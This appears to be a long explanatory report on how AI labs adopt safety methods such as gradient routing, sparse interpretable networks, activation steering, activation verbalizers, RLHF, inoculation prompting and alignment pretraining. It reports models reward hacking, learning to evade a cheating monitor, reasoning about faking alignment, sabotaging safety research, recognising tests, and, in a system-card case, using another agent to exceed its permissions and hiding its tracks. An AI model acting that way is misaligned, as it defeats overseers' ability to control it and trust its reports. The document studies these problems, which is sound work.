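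With GRAM, a user could have all four subjects at once without the model getting worse at any of them, whereas the LoRA weights interfered with one another. GRAM also removed knowledge more effectively when half the data had no labels. On the removed subjects, it did only as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for both LoRA and filtering. A lab with a good classifier and only a few types of customer might not need either advantage. But the experiment contained little text on each subject, which suits LoRA, and the result might change with more text.

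In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea after pretraining. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards during reinforcement learning by cheating. They froze a finished model and added two sets of neurons. When a monitor detected cheating, only the second set learned from that attempt, and the team deleted it after training.

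In an arithmetic game with three ways to cheat, the monitor could detect only one. Penalising the model for that one taught it to use another in about 26% of its attempts. With gradient routing, cheating fell to nearly zero after the deletion, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. The monitor's output did not affect the reward under gradient routing, so the model gained nothing by learning to evade it.

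Ward and colleagues used models with up to 8 billion weights for reinforcement learning and 32 billion for fine-tuning on examples. They believe these are the largest gradient-routing experiments so far, up from a previous maximum of 5 billion. They could probably work at this size because they no longer had to pretrain anything. A lab could also try this version on a model it already has, although Ward and colleagues haven't tested it with the language-model monitors a lab would probably use.

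Ghosal and colleagues instead built the option of removal into pretraining for every source. When their model trains on a Wikipedia article, it uses 500 neurons that are always active and a random set of 100, determined by the article's name, from a shared pool of 8,000. Articles share neurons in the pool, but each has a different combination, and facts found in only one article tend to collect in its combination. In a model with a billion weights, switching off an article's combination gave results close to those of retraining without the article. This could help a company that receives takedown requests from publishers, but only if it defined the sources the right way before training. If it sorted the text by publisher, it would have no simple way to remove a single author.

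### The case for readable networks

Some researchers want to change the network so that people can understand how it reaches an answer. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for this in 2019, when she urged people making high-stakes decisions to use interpretable models instead of explaining black-box models after the fact.

She mainly argues that an explanation added afterwards can't be completely faithful. If it matched the original model in every case, it could replace that model. So it must sometimes be wrong, and the user doesn't know when. She also disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate, at least for data such as medical or criminal records, where each column already means something. One of her examples is a list of three simple rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicted re-arrest about as well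 as a proprietary scoring system used in American courts.

Text has no such columns, and nobody has written a short list of rules that can hold a conversation. To apply Rudin's advice to language models, developers need a network that can learn complicated tasks and still be readable.

### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

In an ordinary, or dense, network, each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and most neurons seem to do several unrelated jobs. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, from OpenAI, forced nearly all the connections to be zero. After every training step, they applied

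W ← top_k(W − ηU)

where W is a table of weights, ηU is the ordinary update, and top_k keeps the k largest weights, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually reduced k. In the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many different jobs.

The team trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks. In one, the model had to close a quotation with the same mark that opened it, either single or double. For each task, the researchers removed as much of the network as they could while maintaining performance, fixing the removed parts at their average activations. The remaining part, called a circuit, was about 16 times smaller than the circuit in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

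The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections, and a person can follow all of it:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text.
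3. A positive signal makes the model produce a double mark, and a negative one makes it produce a single mark.

The model could still do the task when the researchers removed everything except this circuit, but it failed when they removed only the circuit.

Gao and colleagues also predicted a mistake by reading a circuit. One model decided how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They realised that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did close long nested lists wrongly. Such lists caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that studying readable models can teach researchers something about ordinary ones.

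The circuits quickly became harder to read. Each of the three that the team studied closely took a researcher about a day. The parts that handle quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the network, while the main parts of the bracket circuit have 283. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights could be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models.

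### The cost of sparsity

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as a dense one of similar ability, both to train and to run. At that ratio, training a sparse model as capable as Olmo 3 32B would cost between $275 million and $2.75 billion, instead of $2.75 million. In Leike's terms, the tax on each answer would be at least 9,900%.

Some of this comes from immature software, and some from the hardware. AI chips get most of their speed from circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On an H100, these circuits can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. When the non-zero weights are scattered, the chip either uses its fast circuits to multiply zeros or uses the slower ones instead. Even chips designed for sparse networks would need extra space for wiring. Gao and colleagues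 conclude that such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier.

This is the strongest reply to Rudin for language models. She could argue that interpretable models are no less accurate because she had examples that showed it. The best available interpretable language model is at least a hundred times less efficient than an ordinary one, so a company that took this approach would have a far weaker model than its competitors. Her advice still applies to a hospital choosing a risk score based on a table of test results, because the hospital faces no such penalty.

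Sparse models might come to need less extra computing. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model that limits how many neurons are active at once, rather than how many connections exist, and reports that a moderate increase in width can make up for extreme sparsity of that kind. But *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey published in November 2026, still reports that weight-sparse models need much more computing and are difficult to keep readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

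OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the work "a very ambitious bet" and suggests two ways forward. One is to make training for readability more efficient, which might make it easier to use in production. The other is to extract sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues tried the second by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark.

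With bridges, a lab could keep its ordinary model and train the readable, sparse one afterwards, which would make the method an add-on. But Rudin's objection would then apply again, because the sparse model only approximates the ordinary one and may misrepresent it in the cases that matter.

### Why labs might hold back

Developers have said fairly little about the obstacles to adopting these methods. Anthropic notes that nobody has tested GRAM at frontier scale or in a production pipeline, that the experiments measured prediction rather than performance on real tasks, and that some dangerous knowledge may be impossible to separate from general knowledge. Roland and colleagues add that using GRAM in production would take significant effort and introduce complexity that leading developers "may prefer to avoid". Two of these researchers are at Anthropic, but most work at AE Studio, so their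 comment is more a guess about labs than a lab's account of its own decision. OpenAI cites the computing power that sparse models need as an obstacle. Neither company has said that it rejected a finished method because it would have to retrain a model.

Judging from the experiments, scale is probably a bigger problem for a new architecture than for a filter. A filter's effect also changes with model size, but filtering produces an ordinary network, which labs already know how to train. The largest GRAM model has 5 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has nearly three trillion. At 5 billion, the GRAM model did unexpectedly well on the subject it was meant to retain, which Roland and colleagues attribute to settings that interact with scale. This surprise was harmless, but a lab would not want a worse one during its main training run.

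No one knows whether the separation would survive post-training, either. If a lab used reinforcement learning to make a GRAM model better at biology, some of the virology knowledge might end up in the general weights. Ghosal and colleagues leave the same question open for their own models.

A new architecture also has to work with software that a lab has spent years tuning. Gao and colleagues decided against some changes that would have sped up training, because restructuring their code would have slowed the research. GRAM suits existing hardware much better, since its modules are ordinary dense blocks. But the training software has to track the subject of each batch of text, and the software that serves the model has to switch modules on and off for different customers, which might make it harder to process their requests together.

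The developer also has to choose the subjects before pretraining, so a danger that nobody thought of will have no module. Filtering the training data has the same drawback, but with GRAM, a developer that chooses badly can leave every module on and have roughly the model it would have had anyway, whereas a filtered model would lack some knowledge of biology. A weight-sparse model has no such fallback, and the lab would have to pay for the whole run before learning whether a large sparse network is readable at all.

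Labs do sometimes adopt new architectures. Many recent large models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, use a mixture-of-experts design, which runs only part of the network for each token. This design also required new training and serving software, but labs adopted it because it gave them more capable models for the same amount of computing. GRAM offers no such gain. It mainly appeals to labs that want to give vetted researchers access to virology knowledge and withhold it from everyone else, and they can already do much of this with a classifier and a list of approved accounts.

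## Steering and reading the activations of a finished model

A lab that wants removable modules or a sparse network has to commit to them before pretraining, but a developer can apply activation steering to a finished model and switch it off at any time. If avoiding retraining were enough to make a safety method spread, steering should be common in products by now.

### How steering works

At a chosen layer, the software changes the activations for each token:

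h ← h + αv

Here h is the list of activations, v is a direction associated with some behaviour, and α sets how strongly to steer. A negative α steers away from the behaviour.

The simplest way to find v is to collect texts that show the behaviour and similar texts that don't, run the model on both, and subtract the averages:

v = mean(h with the behaviour) − mean(h without it)

Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) on flattering answers and (1, 1) on frank ones. The direction for flattery would be the difference, (2, 0). Steering with α = −0.5 would lower the first activation by 1 on every token and leave the second unchanged. A real layer has thousands of activations, so steering one layer of a model with 9 billion weights takes a few thousand additions per token, compared with about 18 billion operations to run the model.

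Choosing α is harder. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes trying to make an AI agent less deferential, so that it would use its tools without asking first. At α = 1 the agent took the initiative slightly more often, by 0.23 standard deviations. At α = 2 the increase was 0.80, and at α = 3 the agent stopped behaving coherently. For another trait, persistence, stronger steering only suppressed the agent's activity.

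Strong steering causes damage partly because the directions for different behaviours overlap, so a push along one also moves the others. The damage depends heavily on the behaviour. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one way of steering Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty lowered its score by 16 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The method was too aggressive because it also steered neutral text, whose activations fell on the dishonest side of its boundary. The same method did little harm when steering the model towards compassion.

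### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called AxBench to compare steering with the obvious alternatives. They tried to make two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, work a given concept into replies to unrelated instructions. A language model then rated each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it was fluent, and whether it followed the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings:

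score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/fluency + 1/instruction)

The score is zero if any rating is zero, as when a reply mentions baseball fluently but ignores the question. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. This scoring penalizes steering, because a larger α makes the model worse at following instructions.

In AxBench, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, with an average score of 0.894. Steering with a difference in means scored 0.239. Directions from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break activations into many rarely active features, scored 0.165. LoReFT, which trains a small edit to the activations instead of calculating one from averages, scored 0.741. AxBench also tested how well each method detects a concept in text. Methods that read activations did best on that test, so a direction can be good for recognising a concept but poor for producing it.

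Better steering methods overtook prompting on this benchmark within the year. HyperSteer, which trains a separate network to produce the steering directions, narrowly beat it on both models in 2025. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, started by measuring what a prompt does inside the model. They ran the same reply with and without the steering instruction in front of it and subtracted the activations. The instruction had a strong effect on some tokens and almost none on others, whereas ordinary steering pushes every token equally hard. They therefore trained a small function λ to set the strength for each token:

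h ← h + α · λ(h) · v

Applying this method at every layer gave the best scores in the table below, which covers the AxBench tests built around layer 20 of each model.

| Method | Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | Gemma 2, 9 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | Not reported |
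| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's trained steering | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Steering improved on prompting by expressing the concept more strongly, but the smaller model's replies became noticeably less relevant. Prompting still did better on some other tasks. When Heyman and Vandeputte tested formatting instructions, the larger Gemma model followed 85.7% of them when prompted and at most 71.9% when steered. Using both raised this to 93.1%, so steering may be more useful as a supplement to a prompt than as a replacement.

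Steering looks worse again in a wider test. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods and also measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. On the 9-billion-weight model, Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept rating by 1.30 points out of 2, but made the other measures worse by an average of 12% of their range. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did without also causing more side effects. A developer who needs a very strong effect might still accept the damage. Steering also tended to lose more of its benefit than prompting did when the language changed from English to four others. On the smaller model, prompting kept its full benefit, while difference-in-means steering kept less than half.

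Results for steering with sparse autoencoders have also partly recovered. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose and labelled the features more carefully and set α separately for each one. Their results came close to AxBench's score for LoRA but remained below prompting. They still call steering a form of "controlled" damage, which makes it less useful in production. They see more value in it for research, where it can confirm that a feature causes the behaviour its label describes.

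Prompting is also an add-on, so steering's weak results against it aren't evidence for retraining, though they help explain why a developer might ignore steering. A prompt needs no access to the activations, anyone can read and edit it, and models are trained to follow it. *Mind the coherence gap*, which tested a steering tool from the interpretability company Goodfire in early 2025, also found prompting cheaper and more reliable, although it was only a week-long project.

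Anthropic's response to a safety problem in June 2026 fits this explanation. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that the model had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely fixed this by changing the standing instructions in its chat product, and planned to address it in training for later models.

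### Persona vectors during use and during training

Persona vectors are steering directions for character traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that a developer needs only a description of the trait to extract one. An automated pipeline writes some instructions that encourage the trait and others that discourage it, collects the model's answers under both sets, and takes the difference between the two sets' average activations.

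A developer can use the same vector in two ways. To suppress a trait in a finished model, they can subtract the vector while the model answers. They can also add it during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards, which researchers call preventative steering. Suppose the fine-tuning examples would normally make the model more sycophantic. If the vector already supplies the sycophancy, training changes the weights less in that direction, so the model ends up less sycophantic than it would have been without the vector. Inoculation prompting works similarly but uses an instruction instead of a vector.

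The researchers who developed persona vectors compared these uses in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025). They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. This raised its accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93%, but also made it invent things more often. They then steered against hallucination until the model invented things no more often than before the fine-tuning.

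| How they steered | Accuracy on the new facts | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 93% | Baseline |
| Vector subtracted during use | 37% | Substantially worse |
| Vector added during fine-tuning | 79% | Preserved |

Steering during use reduced accuracy on the new facts by 56 points, four times as much as steering during training. This may be because stating an unfamiliar fact and inventing one look similar inside the model, so suppressing one suppresses the other. Chen and Arditi also tried preventative steering on ordinary medical data that didn't encourage any bad trait, and it had a negligible effect on MMLU scores. That would make preventative steering safer to use routinely, before anyone knows whether a dataset has a problem.

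An outside team, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), has since checked part of this result in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They applied the method to three models with 7 to 14 billion weights. For each model and trait, the MMLU score varied by at most 2.1 points as they raised α. They didn't measure MMLU for steering during use, so the evidence that such steering does more damage still comes mainly from one small model.

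Tang and colleagues also found changes that MMLU doesn't capture. They fine-tuned the models on examples of hallucination, which badly weakened the models' refusals. Adding the hallucination vector during this training reversed much of the damage. On one model, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, though it still hallucinated a great deal. The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. For a Llama model, harmful requests succeeded slightly more often on one test (up from 8.2% to 11.9%) and slightly less often on another.

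The side effects on safety were mostly good in these experiments, but they were unintended. The vector also worked less well on its target than it had for Chen and Arditi. In the hallucination tests, at least 70% of the trait remained at the strongest setting on every model, perhaps because Tang and colleagues steered only one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all of them.

If these results hold for larger models, the training-time version is better than the add-on. It also adds little work for a developer who already plans to fine-tune. The experiments don't show whether any company has used preventative steering on a released model.

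### Steering in a released product

At least one major product had a documented plan to use steering, which lasted about two days. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its system card described a safeguard against people using the model to develop competing frontier models. According to the original passage, quoted in Willison (2026), the safeguard would limit the model's effectiveness "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors," or fine-tuning of a small set of weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and did not plan to tell users.

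Steering suits this purpose unusually well. It often makes a model less capable when it changes a behaviour, which most developers want to avoid, but here the aim was to make the model less capable at one kind of work. It is unclear from the card which of the listed methods Anthropic was using, or on how many requests, so the card is better evidence that the company was prepared to use steering in a product than that it relied on it.

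Many researchers were furious. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies". Anthropic soon reversed the policy, and by June 11 it had rewritten the card so that flagged requests would visibly go to an older Opus model instead.

Anthropic's explanation, quoted at length in the blogger thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, doesn't mention any technical failure of steering. The company had chosen hidden safeguards because it could target them narrowly and release them quickly. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so it has to cover more requests, including more harmless ones. Anthropic concluded that hiding the safeguards had been "the wrong tradeoff" and that users should know which safeguards apply to them.

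The episode also shows why it is hard to judge from public information how common steering is. Users can't reliably tell a steered answer from an ordinary bad one. Other developers could be steering their products without outsiders knowing, and a company that has seen Anthropic's experience has less reason to mention it.

The use of steering in audits is better documented. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may behave better when they do. To check this, auditors can find the direction associated with recognising a test, steer against it, and see whether the model behaves worse. The June card has a section on inhibiting these representations in Claude Mythos 5. Another section covers steering against "grader awareness", the model's recognition that its work will be graded, and reports that this changed how the model communicated in coding tasks.

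### From activation oracles to activation verbalizers

Each of the probes that Anthropic and Google use as filters can detect only the property it was trained to detect. An activation oracle, which is a language model fine-tuned to take another model's activations as input, can answer many different questions about those activations in ordinary English.

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, December 2025) builds on an existing method, LatentQA, by training models on a wider range of tasks. These tasks are answering questions about activations, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the words that came before or after a given set of activations. The last task needs no human labels, so it can use almost any text.

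One demonstration used a model fine-tuned to play a guessing game in which it had to lead the user to a secret word, "tree", without saying it. An activation oracle read the model's activations and identified the purpose of the game and the word, both of which an auditor who saw only the conversation would have had to guess.

It is hard to tell how much an oracle learns from activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone. If a prompt mentions a bomb, an oracle that reports thoughts of a bomb may have given the auditor no information beyond the prompt. A fair test therefore needs facts that are in the activations but can't be inferred from the text. The paper proposes better training conversations and activations from several layers at once, but predicts the largest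 gains from a better version of the word-prediction task.

Less than four months after the oracle paper, Anthropic was using a similar tool, called an activation verbalizer, on its most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7, covers this model, which the company offered only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card's methods, the verbalizer was an earlier version of Mythos Preview trained to describe the activations at a single token in words.

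The card describes cases in which the model covered up wrongdoing, including one in which it had worked around limits on its permissions. Secondhand accounts say that the model used another agent to get access it hadn't been given, then wrote code that hid its tracks. The verbalizer's descriptions of the activations on that code referred to cleaning up to avoid detection. The model's written reasoning didn't mention this, so a monitor that read only the text could have mistaken the code for routine cleanup.

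A verbalizer can also confabulate, producing a fluent description that doesn't match what the activations represent. The model that writes the description was trained on a lot of text about people hiding what they did, so it might add a motive of concealment that the activations don't represent. *White-Box Interpretability* reports that Anthropic treated repeated mentions of a concept across many tokens as solid evidence. This helps against random errors, but less against an error the verbalizer makes whenever code looks suspicious.

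Steering offers a more direct check, because changing an activation shows whether it affects behaviour. Anthropic made vectors for emotions by contrasting the model's activations on stories about characters who felt them. Secondhand accounts of the card report that steering Mythos Preview towards calm made harmful actions more likely. The summary describes a more general pattern in which vectors for positive emotions increased destructive actions and vectors for negative ones reduced them. One possible explanation is that something like worry normally restrains the model. Whatever the cause, a developer who steered a product towards calm to make it safer might have made it more dangerous.

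### Why auditors adopted these tools sooner

Auditors can tolerate much more damage from steering than companies can accept in a product. If steering makes a model somewhat incoherent, an auditor can still learn whether the model behaves differently when it doesn't recognize that it is being tested, and no customer sees the result. A company that steered every answer this way would be selling a worse model.

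Errors also matter less in an audit than in a live filter. An auditor can treat a verbalizer's description as a lead and check it against the transcript, other tokens or a steering experiment. A filter has no time for such checks because it must decide within seconds whether to interrupt a user. Auditors can also afford to run a second large model on the activations from a few thousand suspicious transcripts, but running it on every token a product generates would multiply the cost of each answer. Probes have reached products because they avoid both problems, at least when a better classifier checks what they flag.

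Auditors also have fewer alternatives than product teams. A product team can write a prompt to make an assistant more cheerful, but an auditor can't rely on asking a model whether it has recognised a test, because the answer might be part of the behaviour under investigation. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 often showed signs of recognising tests and reasoning about grading, and did not always put this into words. Reading or changing the activations is one of the few ways to investigate reasoning that a model doesn't write out.

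An auditor also has to study the model that the company intends to release. Retraining it to make it easier to inspect would produce a different model, whose good behaviour might not carry over to the original. Avoiding retraining is therefore close to a requirement for an auditor, while for a product team it is a convenience to weigh against the benefits of prompts, filters and planned fine-tuning.

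Personal connections probably also helped Anthropic adopt the method quickly. Chen and Arditi did their follow-up work in the company's fellowship programme, under one of its interpretability researchers. A team elsewhere with an equally good method might have waited longer for a lab to try it, particularly since outsiders can't read a closed model's activations.

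## Post-training methods that labs adopted quickly

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the most widely used safety methods for language models, is a form of retraining. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind those people prefer. The Frontier Model Forum describes RLHF as typical practice, so labs don't avoid all methods that change a model's weights. Some newer training methods reached products even faster than RLHF did.

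### How human feedback became standard

RLHF usually has three steps:

1. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer fine-tunes a pretrained model to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and people rank them. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people prefer.
3. The first model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the first model's weights to raise the scores.

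In the second step, the reward model learns from pairs of answers by minimising

loss = − log σ(r_better − r_worse)

Here r_better and r_worse are the reward model's scores for the answer people preferred and the one they didn't, and σ converts the difference into a probability. If two answers score 2 and 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that a person would choose the first. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first and 1.31 if they chose the second.

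The third step needs a restraint, because reinforcement learning tends to find strange answers that the reward model overrates. The developer therefore subtracts a penalty from each score:

reward = r − β · log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new is the probability the model now gives its answer, p_old is the probability it gave the same answer before reinforcement learning, and β sets how strongly training discourages drift from the earlier model.

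Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, used this method to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The InstructGPT models also beat GPT-3 given a prompt designed to make it follow instructions, so retraining worked better than the obvious add-on. They were more truthful and less toxic than GPT-3, and lost little on standard language tests.

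A model with 1.3 billion weights needs less than 1% as much compute per token as one with 175 billion. The alignment tax was therefore negative for OpenAI customers' tasks, since a much smaller model with post-training could replace a larger one without it.

OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for all its customers in January 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that the customers who tested it much preferred it, though it did slightly worse than GPT-3 on some academic tests. OpenAI said this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to a product. Leike, who helped lead the work, warned that a model so good at following instructions would be easier to abuse, for example by someone who wanted racist text.

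His warning raises the question of whether RLHF should count as a safety method. OpenAI's customers wanted a model that did what they asked, which only partly overlaps with wanting a safe one. But developers later used the same kind of training to teach models to refuse harmful requests. They had already paid for the human raters, reward models and software to meet commercial demand, so safety teams could use them at much lower cost.

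### Asking a model to cheat during training

Reinforcement learning can also make a model less safe by teaching it to cheat, for example by ending a program before its tests can run. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also misbehaved in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging safety research. This spread of misbehaviour from a narrow task to many others is called emergent misalignment. When the researchers asked one of the models about its goals, half of its answers included reasoning about pretending to be aligned.

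A developer could prevent this by fixing the tests, but finding every flaw is difficult and expensive. Inoculation prompting leaves the flaws in place and changes the prompt instead. During training, the developer adds a line to the prompt asking the model to cheat or saying that cheating is acceptable, then removes the line after training.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning models on examples that taught a useful skill and a bad habit together. In one dataset of mathematics problems, the user always guessed the right answer, so a model could learn either to solve the problem or just to agree. Asking for the bad habit during training made the model less likely to show it afterwards, and the model still learned most of the skill. This worked better than the add-on alternative of training normally and changing only the prompt used afterwards.

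They explain the effect as a lack of pressure to change. Suppose a model gives probability p to cheating on a task, and the training example shows a cheat. In the simplest case, training pushes the model towards cheating by an amount proportional to

1 − p

If the model would normally cheat 2% of the time, p is 0.02 and the push is 0.98. If an instruction to cheat has already raised p to 0.90, the push is 0.10, and the weights change much less. Wichers and colleagues found that the prompts that caused the most cheating before training generally gave the most protection, as this explanation predicts. A developer can therefore compare candidate prompts without fine-tuning on each one, though the relationship is noisy.

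Tan and colleagues, who proposed the name in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, showed that the method can be selective. They fine-tuned a model on Spanish answers written in all capitals, with an instruction to speak Spanish. Without the instruction, the model wrote English in capitals.

The lack of pressure can't fully explain MacDiarmid and colleagues' reinforcement learning results, because their models still learned to cheat on over 99% of tasks. The inoculation prompt stopped the cheating from spreading to other behaviour. The researchers think the prompt changed what cheating implied about the model. Lying during a party game that requires it is poor evidence that someone is a liar, and similarly, cheating with permission may not push a model towards being generally dishonest.

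In experiments Anthropic published in November 2025, inoculation prompting reduced misalignment by 75–90%. Openly inviting the models to cheat made them cheat more, but a milder instruction, that the task was only to make the grading script pass, reduced misalignment by a similar amount. Anthropic said at the time that it had already started using the technique to train Claude.

The method suits labs unusually well because it adds a sentence to prompts in a training run the lab already plans to do. If the sentence doesn't help, the lab can reword it before the next run.

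### How well the inoculation holds

Outside teams have had mixed results. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on programming problems whose tests were wrong, so it could pass only by cheating. Versions that learned to cheat became more misaligned, but with inoculation prompts they scored about the same as versions that had never learned to cheat. However, Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

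More worryingly, models trained with inoculation prompts may still misbehave when given certain prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used inoculation prompts while fine-tuning models on insecure code, obvious lies and answers in the persona of Hitler. The models behaved well on the standard tests, but some of the misbehaviour returned when the researchers added a system prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt, even if it had the opposite meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that best revive the behaviour produce activations close to those of the inoculation prompt.

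This problem may affect Anthropic's use of the method less. Dubiński and colleagues found that less of the misbehaviour came back when models had trained on their own answers, or on answers that included reasoning, and Anthropic's reinforcement learning probably does both. But some misbehaviour always came back, and all the study's experiments used fine-tuning, so the size of the risk in Claude is unknown.

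Other common remedies had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip. In models trained on insecure code, later training on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour did not fully remove a similar fault. A developer who rejected inoculation prompting because of this weakness would still need to find a better remedy.

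The method also requires a developer to know which behaviour to name. Wichers and colleagues list this as a limitation, and Jose found in earlier work that complex unwanted behaviours need very specific prompts. The method can suppress an unwanted behaviour without teaching the right one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that models trained this way rarely corrected a user's false claim about a mathematics problem.

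### Documents about well-behaved AI

A model learns how AI systems are expected to behave from pretraining text that includes a lot of science fiction and many articles about AI systems deceiving people. Some researchers worry that the model then behaves that way, and have tried to change what it learns by training it on better examples.

In an early version of the idea, Korbak and colleagues (2023) scored pretraining text for undesirable content and labeled each piece good or bad, so that the model learned from both but could tell them apart. They then prompted the trained model with the "good" label. This greatly reduced undesirable text in small models, but required changing the pretraining data from the start.

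Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, instead added new documents. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. In one version, about 1% of the text was synthetic stories, articles and lectures in which an AI system faced a high-stakes choice and did the right thing. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned.

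| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Even after post-training, and with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about aligned AI.

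Tice and colleagues then tried adding the documents only in an extra billion tokens of training after midtraining. After post-training, and without the special prompt, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on the documents throughout pretraining. Each full run took about 20,000 chip-hours, or $40,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The extra billion tokens would account for roughly $70 of that, not counting the work of producing the documents. A lab could therefore get most of the benefit without training a new base model.

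Tice and colleagues call the loss of general ability minimal, at two to four percentage points on average over seven tests. The drop was larger on MMLU, the 57-subject exam, where adding the documents late lowered the score from 53% to 47%. A lab would want to know whether that drop was due to chance before using the method, but the researchers could not afford to repeat the runs.

Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well as an agent. OpenAI tested the same documents on a model similar to its o4-mini, in a project led by Korbak, who had since joined the company. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the documents still improved multiple-choice answers after reasoning training, though by less than before. They made no clear difference when the model was tested as an agent. In chat tests, stories about misaligned AI often helped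 as much as stories about aligned AI, so the benefit may have come from making the model think about alignment at all.

OpenAI left safety training out of this experiment to isolate the effect of the documents, though a production model would have both the documents and safety training. The team said it studied midtraining because changes at that stage are "easier to derisk than pretraining interventions and therefore more likely to be adopted". This supports a narrower version of the adoption hypothesis, in which adoption depends more on the stage of training than on whether the weights change.

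### Explaining the reasons for good behaviour

Documents can also explain why a model should behave in a certain way. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained one model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences as a liking for affordable things, and another on documents that explained them as a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both models on identical conversations that expressed those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first model came to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

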